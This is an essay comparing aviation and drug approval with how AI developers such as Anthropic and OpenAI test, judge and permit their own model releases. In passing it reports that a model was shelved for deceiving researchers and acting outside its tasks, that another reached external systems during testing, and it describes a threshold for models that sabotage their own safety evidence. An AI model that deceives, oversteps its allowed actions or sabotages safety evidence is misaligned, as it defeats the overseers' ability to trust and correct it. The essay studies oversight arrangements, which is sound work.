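# Delegated self-certification in aviation and medicine as a precedent for AI deployment approval

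## Who tests, who judges and who permits

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design, or a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. No agency has the same standing power over artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready for the public. People who want that to change have for years cited the approval of aircraft and medicines as an example to follow.

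On 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Three days later, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, put the comparison in its popular form in a post: "We do not let airlines certify their own planes and grade each other." He added that nuclear operators and drug manufacturers are not allowed to do this either. The phrase "grade each other" is probably a reply to President Trump, who had told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

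Airlines do not certify planes, but employees of the manufacturers carry out much of the certification. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, which dates from the months when regulators had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes, cites a 2013 government report that people outside the FAA performed over 90 percent of certification tasks, though that figure does not show who handled the hardest ones. Drug companies similarly run the trials on which the FDA judges their drugs. Yet the FAA insists that it "has never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft". That statement is compatible with the 90 percent figure only if we distinguish between the several jobs that "certify" can describe.

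### Three jobs

Any approval involves testing, judging and permitting. To test an aircraft wing, for example, engineers bend it until it breaks and record the load as evidence. To judge the wing, someone compares that load with the load the regulations require and signs a finding that the wing complies. Finally, someone with the power to permit it allows the aircraft into service. The same people could do all three tasks, or different people could do each, and approval regimes differ mainly in how they divide the work.

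The manufacturer does much of the testing of an aircraft design, and FAA pilots and engineers take part in ground and flight tests. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a unit inside the company to do certification work on the agency's behalf. Employees in that unit, known as unit members, make many of the findings that the design meets the rules. The FAA itself issues the type certificate, which is its approval of the design.

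The company can even do some of the permitting. Each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly, and the FAA may authorise unit members to issue these certificates. They must inspect the aircraft, document their findings, and send the paperwork to the agency after issuing the certificate. An employee of the manufacturer can therefore sign the federal document that clears one of the manufacturer's own aeroplanes to fly, though this authority covers individual aircraft and not the design they share.

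Drug approval follows a different pattern. A drug's sponsor is the company that pays for and runs the drug's trials and applies for its approval. According to *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), the sponsor tests a molecule on animals and then on people, in a series of trials that the FDA follows on roughly the same schedule as the sponsor, though with less precision. The sponsor then submits an enormous dossier of results and manufacturing data, which the FDA uses to decide whether the drug may go on sale. The sponsor therefore produces nearly all the evidence, but no unit of its employees decides on the FDA's behalf whether that evidence is good enough.

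A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Carpenter and Ezell add that such systems usually serve many purposes, cost a great deal to develop, are prone to misuse and pose risks to society at large. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can find security holes in software or copy itself out of its developer's computers. Deployment means putting the model to use, usually by releasing it to customers or the public, although a developer can also deploy a model among its own staff.

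An AI developer runs most of the evaluations on its own model. It compares the results with its safety framework, the rules it wrote and published on which risks to test for and which results would stop or restrict a release, and then decides whether to release the model. Outsiders also have a part in the testing. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026). Under the September accord, the companies also agreed to work with "independent auditors", wording quoted from the accord in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Neither arrangement lets an outsider refuse a release.

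| | Testing | Judging | Permitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft designs | Manufacturer, with the FAA taking part in some tests | Manufacturer's employees acting for the FAA on much of the work, FAA staff on the rest | FAA |
| Drugs | Sponsor | FDA | FDA |
| Frontier AI models | Developer, with some government and outside evaluators | Developer | Developer, with occasional government intervention |

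The FAA delegates much of the judging, the FDA leaves only the testing to the company, and an AI developer mostly tests, judges and permits its own product. Khanna's sentence is true of drugs whether "certify" means "permit" or "judge", but it is true of aircraft designs only if "certify" means "permit". No single company in either aviation or medicine does all three jobs for its own new product, which is a narrower claim than the one in the post but still a substantial one.

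The testing column makes a drug sponsor and an AI developer look more alike than they are. Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and the power to refuse reinforce each other. A regulator probably sets a higher bar for launching a product than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. The regulator can specify those methods because the firm needs its approval. A sponsor designs a trial knowing that a sceptical outsider will decide on the result. An AI developer designing an evaluation has to consider critics, customers and sometimes government testers, but the person who will decide on the result works for the same company.

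### Delegation and self-certification

A regulator that delegates gives part of its legal authority to a private person or company, and can limit, supervise and take back that authority. A company that self-certifies declares that its product meets a standard, without exercising a regulator's authority or needing a regulator's decision. The two can be hard to tell apart, because in either case an engineer employed by the company reads a test report and signs a form.

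Delegation and self-certification differ in what the government can do when it stops trusting a company. If the FAA loses confidence in a company's delegated unit, it can withdraw the delegation, and the company's aircraft then has to wait for FAA staff to make the findings it still needs. A company that certifies itself has no delegation to withdraw, so an official who distrusts its declaration has to find some other law to act under.

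Delegation is also an old and fairly ordinary practice. The FAA says it has been part of aviation safety since the 1920s. The agency relies on it because its certification service has only a little over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to oversee nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. Congress has repeatedly told the agency to delegate more. Other regulators delegate too. Brookings cites the Department of Agriculture, which adopted a rule handing parts of hog inspection to slaughterhouse employees.

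The legal distinction can weaken in practice, however. Congress allowed the FAA to delegate work to Boeing on condition that the FAA monitored Boeing, and monitoring requires people who understand the work. A task force found that the FAA lacked such people in the case of the 737 MAX. Without them, a delegated finding comes close to being the company's own opinion issued in the government's name. The FAA's "never" is therefore accurate as a statement about legal authority, but whether it accurately describes how the agency approved a particular aeroplane depends on how closely the agency was watching.

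AI developers have no delegated authority of this kind, because no agency has a general power over releases that it could delegate. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to show models to the government before release. Under the order, nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer certifies itself when it announces that its new model has met the thresholds in its safety framework.

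Few people in the debate deny this. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" at the signing of the accord. He was praising AI companies for almost exactly what the FAA denies ever having allowed aircraft makers to do. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the accord "formalizes industry self-regulation". State law changes this only slightly. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers publish their safety frameworks, but *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says this still "leaves them grading their own homework". Its author promotes a rival scheme of independent verification and so has an interest in saying this, but the remark fairly describes who does the judging.

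"Delegated self-certification" is a loose name for the aviation arrangement. Strictly, the term is a contradiction, because a company that acts on delegated authority is not acting on its own. Before an agency could authorize AI developers' employees to make findings on its behalf, Congress would have to give an agency the power to refuse a release. Without that step, a proposal to let AI companies "do what Boeing does" would not change what they already do.

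### From "An FDA for Algorithms" to the accord

The comparison with drugs predates the current generation of AI models. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that complex drugs resemble "black-box algorithms", programs whose workings outsiders cannot read, and that dangerous algorithms might cause crises like those the FDA had faced over a century. The passage reproduced in the AI Now Institute's history of the idea covers the agency's past at least as much as its procedures. Tutt writes there that the FDA met steep resistance at every stage and became a fixture because it could respond to health crises and prevent them. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell later proposed drug-style trials for algorithms, with trigger points for closer review, by analogy with the FDA's stricter treatment of medicines than of food supplements.

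The idea reached Congress in 2023, at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI oversight. Carpenter and Ezell recount that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" that would weigh risks against benefits before large-scale deployment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar proposal without the FDA analogy. In testimony quoted by the AI Now Institute, he called for an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, and independent experts would determine whether they complied. If Congress had adopted the plan, OpenAI would no longer have had the authority to permit its own deployments, and outsiders would have taken over much of the judging.

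Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the case for licences at greater length that year in *Frontier AI Regulation*, citing air travel and drug manufacturing as industries where companies already need a government's permission. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson answered that an FDA for algorithms would lead to "technological stagnation". In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell complained that the discussion had relied on "vague metaphors", and they offered a definition. Under what they call approval regulation, a regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. A rule that developers must report their test results to the government does not qualify, because the government decides nothing based on them. By the same reasoning, a power to block products would not qualify if the decision did not draw on a required test.

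Washington produced something like each of these halves, separately, within about two months of 2026. On 6 May, in an interview reported by Fortune, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order under which AI models that might create security vulnerabilities could be released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The draft that followed was much weaker. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes a voluntary scheme giving the government 90 days' access to certain models before launch, with the National Security Agency running classified evaluations. Görgen thinks the FDA comparison does not hold up, and objects most to the choice of tester, because the FDA is a civilian agency whose evaluations the public can read and whose decisions companies can challenge in court. Trump called off the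 signing on 21 May, hours before it was due, worried that even this scheme might slow American companies down.

The final order, which Trump signed on 2 June, cut the period of access to "up to 30 days". Tech Policy Press pointed out that both the draft and the final order rule out the licensing that the FDA comparison implied. The government gained access to some of the evidence but no power to act on it.

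Within weeks officials had nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of its Mythos model and paused the launch of an OpenAI model, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). A Brookings commentary on federal AI law describes the export-control authority used against Anthropic as an opaque "kill switch". These interventions were a form of permitting, but no law had set the tests a model must pass to avoid them. On 3 July, after the interventions, the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI" under Trump. But two weeks later the White House was reportedly exploring a safety regulator, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026).

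The accord came in September, when Trump also suggested, according to The Straits Times, that a ten-person board might police the safety of AI tools. The existing government testers were poorly prepared for a larger role. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

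## How AI models are approved for release today

Leading AI developers put each new model through an internal procedure with tests, thresholds, a written assessment and a final signature. On paper, this looks much like a regulator's procedure, except that the developer carries it out.

### One model at Anthropic

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published the system card for its most capable large language model up to then. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the release of the model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can protect people or harm them. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in the same way in June, keeping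 the less restricted version for trusted partners, according to their *System Card* (2026).

At the end of the procedure, Anthropic therefore had to decide who would get which version and how much each version would refuse to do, as well as whether to release the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the safeguards in the successor, Fable 5.2, divert many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and teams whose legitimate work is hindered can apply for adjusted settings.

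The safety framework behind the September release was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It has four main thresholds, and a model that crosses any of them needs stronger protection. Two concern chemical and biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new type without recruiting from the few hundred world-leading specialists. The third threshold covers sabotage, for instance by a model that employees rely on heavily and that could corrupt its successors' training or the evidence about its own safety. The fourth covers the automation of AI research.

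A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for research automation if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress ran at double the rate it would otherwise expect and automation plausibly explained much of the increase. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, and the yearly gains multiply. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, so two years of such progress in one year is a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

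The judgement is less mechanical than these figures suggest. Someone still has to decide what rate of progress to expect and how much of any acceleration to attribute to automation. Anthropic concedes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. In February, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Unlike an engineer judging a wing test, who knows the required load, Anthropic's staff often have to argue about what the requirement should be.

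### Who signs and who can object

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company says it will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments too. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission.

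Risk Reports come out only every three to six months, and Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about half a year. When Anthropic makes a model generally available that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. For a smaller increase in capability, the public may see little beyond the system card.

The chief executive and the officer can approve the report alone unless a major reason for going ahead is Anthropic's argument that its model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose much of it. In that case, the board and the trust must also give their approval.

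Outsiders have a weaker position. Since April the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there, a stricter rule than one might expect from a voluntary policy. But Anthropic's policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust, after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, and then has 30 days to comment publicly. A critical review could embarrass Anthropic, but it would come after the decision had been made. The company says it will try to move the review earlier.

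Employees can object as well, and at least 200 of them see the Risk Report without redactions. The public gets a redacted version, and Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also published results of outside testing by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The higher estimate did not stop the release. Under the framework, a Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but no level of risk automatically forbids a launch.

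Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0 of the framework, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company now says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

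The argument about competitors is serious and a company can hold it in good faith, but it makes the standard depend on what other companies do and on Anthropic's own reading of their conduct. In aviation, a manufacturer cannot justify a weak design on the grounds that a competitor's is weaker.

The company can also rewrite the standard. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. According to its log for 2024, the company finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months. It argued that hurried tests are worse, which is probably right, but a company with an outside regulator would have had to persuade the regulator before extending the limit.

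### The same decision at OpenAI

On the day Anthropic published its card, OpenAI announced that its new model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest danger level for cybersecurity in its own framework. OpenAI had never before given a model that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

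The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose April 2025 version has two main levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards are necessary, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Astra went on sale later in September, so the highest rating on the scale led to more safeguards rather than a ban.

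OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European rules, sorts risks into tiers and commits the company not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. This rule is firmer than Anthropic's weighing of risks against benefits. Some of OpenAI's methods are also cautious. It treats a single round of testing as showing the least a model can do, since users may later draw more out of it, and it has counted models as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. But OpenAI sets no fixed level for acceptable risk. It decides by "holistic judgment" and says only that it "may" seek the views of outside experts.

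The arrangements behind these documents were unsettled for much of 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had got into external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, and that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

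That incident exposes a limit of any procedure that concentrates on release, because the model reached outside systems before OpenAI had released it to anyone. OpenAI has since put more weight on the earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff and use by outside customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

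### Two refusals

A company that approves its own products can also reject them. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not "quite met the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* account of the internal tests, in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. These faults undermined what was supposed to be the model's main improvement over GPT-6 Astra, its ability to work without human help.

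The decision had a downside for OpenAI, though perhaps not a huge one. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had other new products. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet is hard to find in OpenAI's published rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for loss of control, which cover deception and unauthorised action, but OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern AI systems improving themselves. The company seems to have withheld the model under a standard that outsiders could not have applied themselves. The decision speaks well of its caution, but if OpenAI's leaders had seen the same results and decided to launch, critics would have had trouble showing that they had broken a rule.

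Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists this pause among several voluntary measures. Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones.

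Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier. The delay is some evidence that a company will refuse itself permission even when doing so hurts its business. But Anthropic chose the condition for ending the release pause and will decide when its filters are good enough. Amodei writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Both companies acted voluntarily, since no law required either of them to hold back.

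### What states and the European Union require

Outsiders have also begun to make demands of AI companies. The table compares the main demands by the task each one moves out of the company. It includes only those that had legal force or a public commitment behind them in December 2026.

| Measure | Timing | Job moved out of the company | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | No, though penalties can follow |
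| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | None | No, though penalties can follow |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Some judging, to independent auditors | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Some judging, to the European Commission | Not beforehand, but the Commission can restrict a model later |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2026 | Some testing, to federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Not under the order itself |
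| White House accord | Deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Some judging, to auditors the companies hire | No |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model at launch. It also gives self-certification some legal force, because the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that fails to follow the framework it wrote.

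Developers have responded by keeping their legal commitments in separate documents from their better-known ones. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's SB 53 and uses the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that may go further. Anthropic likewise describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. A reader who assumes that California enforces a developer's best-known framework may therefore be looking at the wrong document.

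New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report serious incidents. GovAI points out that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules, which helps explain why the laws require much of what leading developers were already doing.

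*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) identifies Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. But a developer that releases models as often as Anthropic did in 2026 could launch several between audits, so the auditor would be reviewing decisions already made.

The European Union has the strongest powers on this list. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and protect the models against theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Under the code, they give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model around when it goes on the market. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes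 how the company prepares these reports. OpenAI has made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, impose fines, and require a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A provider that has filed its report does not need to wait for the Commission to agree with it, so the decision to launch still depends on the company's judgement. Commission officials who disagree have legal authority to intervene, which American officials mostly lack.

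### The federal arrangement, voluntary or not

Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, federal agencies develop "a classified benchmarking process" and use it to set the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government confidential access for up to 30 days, as Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes. This period comes before the model's release to "other trusted partners", so it may end well before the public can use the model.

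On a literal reading, the order is voluntary. Developers can legally decline to take part, and those that do take part can launch a model regardless of what the testers find. The Internet Governance Project noted at the time that this design pleased people who want the market to lead AI development.

The other reading is that the result is licensing in practice, as a Lawfare analysis from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues. This reading is based on the government's interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI, which followed within weeks. A company that has seen officials pull a competitor's product has a strong reason to volunteer.

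The second reading explains the incentives better, although the first is more accurate about the law. Calling the practice "licensing" may be too generous, because an applicant for a licence can normally find out what standard it has to meet and when it has met it. Here the benchmark is classified, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. A developer can therefore satisfy the testers and still have no protection from a later intervention, and the public cannot tell whether the tests played any part in that intervention.

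The accord of 29 September adds commitments on how the companies govern themselves. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the programme also includes review by company boards. Internal teams and board reviews do not change who does any of the three jobs. Outside auditors could take over part of the judging, but each company will hire its own. The commitments are also voluntary, so a critical audit would not legally prevent a launch.

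The auditors' usefulness will depend on what they can see and whether they can afford to lose the client. Anthropic's policy addresses dependence on the client by ruling out reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Amodei says Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access much like an employee's, and that the accord encourages similar steps across the industry. He wants Congress to write testing, auditing and embedded evaluators into law, with states free in most areas to go further.

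## How the FAA delegates certification to manufacturers

The FAA writes the rules that an aircraft manufacturer must follow, and the manufacturer has to agree with the agency on which rules apply and what will count as proof. Most of the work the FAA delegates comes after that agreement. An AI developer, by contrast, writes the thresholds its models are measured against and can revise them.

Aviation law divides certification into showing and finding. A company applying for a certificate must show, through tests and an argument based on them, that its design complies with each rule, and the FAA must find, or judge, that it does. FAA employees can make a finding themselves or leave it to a designee, a person or organisation that the agency has authorised to act for it. This account comes from the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by five aviation experts whom the US Transportation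 Secretary appointed after the 737 MAX crashes.

### From application to type certificate

A manufacturer usually briefs the FAA on a new design, especially its unusual features, before it formally applies. The agency then assigns a team and decides whether the company needs a new type certificate or can amend an existing one. With an amended certificate, current rules generally apply only to the parts the company changes and the parts those changes affect. The company proposes how to classify its changes and the FAA decides, though it relies heavily on what the company discloses. According to the FAA, an amended certificate typically takes three to five years and a new one takes five to nine.

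The FAA and the manufacturer then agree on the certification basis, the list of regulations the design must satisfy. It normally consists of the rules in force on the application date, so later changes do not affect a design already under way. Agreeing on the list can take years. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, and the FAA established the certification basis in February 2014.

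When a design has features that the rules did not anticipate, the FAA writes a special condition, a regulation for that design alone. A company that wants to achieve a rule's purpose in another way can ask the agency for a finding of equivalent safety or for an exemption. Under the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), documents called issue papers record how the agency and the company negotiate and resolve such questions. No designee may approve a special condition, an exemption, an equivalent-safety finding or an unproven technology. The Special Committee calls these approvals "inherently governmental functions".

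The company also submits certification plans, which set out how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test, flight test or inspection. The plans record which findings the FAA will make and which it will leave to designees. Managers on both sides sign an overall plan, according to the FAA's *Why Create a Plan*. The agency publishes circulars describing methods it will accept, and a company may propose a different method that achieves a similar result. For novel technology, FAA staff must settle the method themselves. Before a wing is tested, both sides should know what load it has to bear and which measurements will count.

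Before a test, inspectors check that the part on the rig matches the drawings, since testing the wrong part proves nothing about the design. The company runs the test, and FAA staff or designees may watch. An authorized person then studies the results and decides whether the design complies with the regulations. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft to verify the company's data.

The company must sign a statement that its design complies with every applicable rule. This requirement dates from 2011, according to *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification*, which the FAA wrote with three trade associations. The statement makes the company legally responsible, but it is not self-certification, because the FAA still decides whether to certify the design. The FAA issues the type certificate after a final board confirms that every part of the plan is complete.

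A type certificate covers only the design. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate for its factory and quality system, and then an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft, tied to its serial number. The FAA can let company employees sign airworthiness certificates, and it can take that power back. It stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume for some aircraft, with the company and the agency issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

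The FAA (2026) announced in July that its findings on production quality over eight months had been comparable whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the task of issuing them to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA and Boeing had issued certificates in alternating weeks, which was a sensible comparison because both sets of aircraft came from the same production system. But Boeing's inspectors knew the agency was comparing them with its own, so the result is weaker evidence of how they will work now that the trial is over. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits.

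### How a hazard rating sets the proof

An airliner has too many parts for anyone to investigate every possible failure with equal care. The manufacturer's engineers therefore examine what each system does, ask what would happen if it failed or malfunctioned, and give each failure a hazard classification. For large aeroplanes, section 25.1309 of the FAA's regulations and its accompanying guidance limit how often each class of failure may occur.

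| Hazard class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some inconvenience for passengers | May exceed 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Major | Clearly reduced safety margins, much heavier workload, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A crew too stretched to be relied on, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
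| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft might have 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally, which limited each one to one per billion flight hours. Because the 100 was assumed rather than counted, the target is better understood as a limit for designers to work within than as a measurement of how safe aircraft are.

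Suppose that losing a certain measurement would be catastrophic, and that the sensor supplying it fails once in 100,000 hours. An aircraft with one sensor misses the target of one failure in a billion hours by a factor of 10,000. With two independent sensors, both would fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours (100,000 × 100,000), which meets the target. This calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently, so engineers must also look for anything that could disable both, such as ice or a shared power supply. No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, so a company cannot argue that one part is so reliable that it needs no backup.

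The rating also determines how much analysis the company has to do. A short review of the design may be enough for a minor failure. For a major failure in a complex system, engineers usually list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, they generally add a fault tree, which works back from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and use it to calculate the accident's probability. Because no test programme runs for a billion hours, companies have to rely on analysis for the rarest failures.

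The severity of the failure that software could cause determines how strictly engineers must develop and check it. They do not give it a failure rate as they would a physical part, because software does not wear out. Under the industry standard DO-178C, software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure must meet 71 objectives, while software that could cause only a minor one must meet 26.

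Much therefore depends on the rating, which the manufacturer proposes. The rating is often based on an assumption about people, such as that pilots will recognise a fault and respond correctly within seconds. The Special Committee notes that no regulation requires a company to tell the FAA its design assumptions, although in practice the critical ones come up when the two discuss methods. If a wrong assumption makes the rating too low, the company does less analysis and the FAA has less reason to look closely. Errors of this kind affected the 737 MAX.

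### Inside a delegated unit

A company that wants an ODA unit, the in-house group that acts for the FAA, must first write a procedures manual describing the unit's responsibilities and how it will carry them out. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA must approve the manual before it can issue the authorisation. The unit must have at least one qualified administrator and enough expert staff for the work it is allowed to do.

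An administrator makes sure that the unit follows FAA policy and its own manual. The administrator must be a full-time employee of the company with at least five years' experience working with the FAA on similar projects. Engineering members of the unit need eight years of progressively more responsible experience. While performing delegated work, members legally represent the FAA and act independently of their employer, which continues to pay them. Congress passed reforms in 2020 to protect them from interference.

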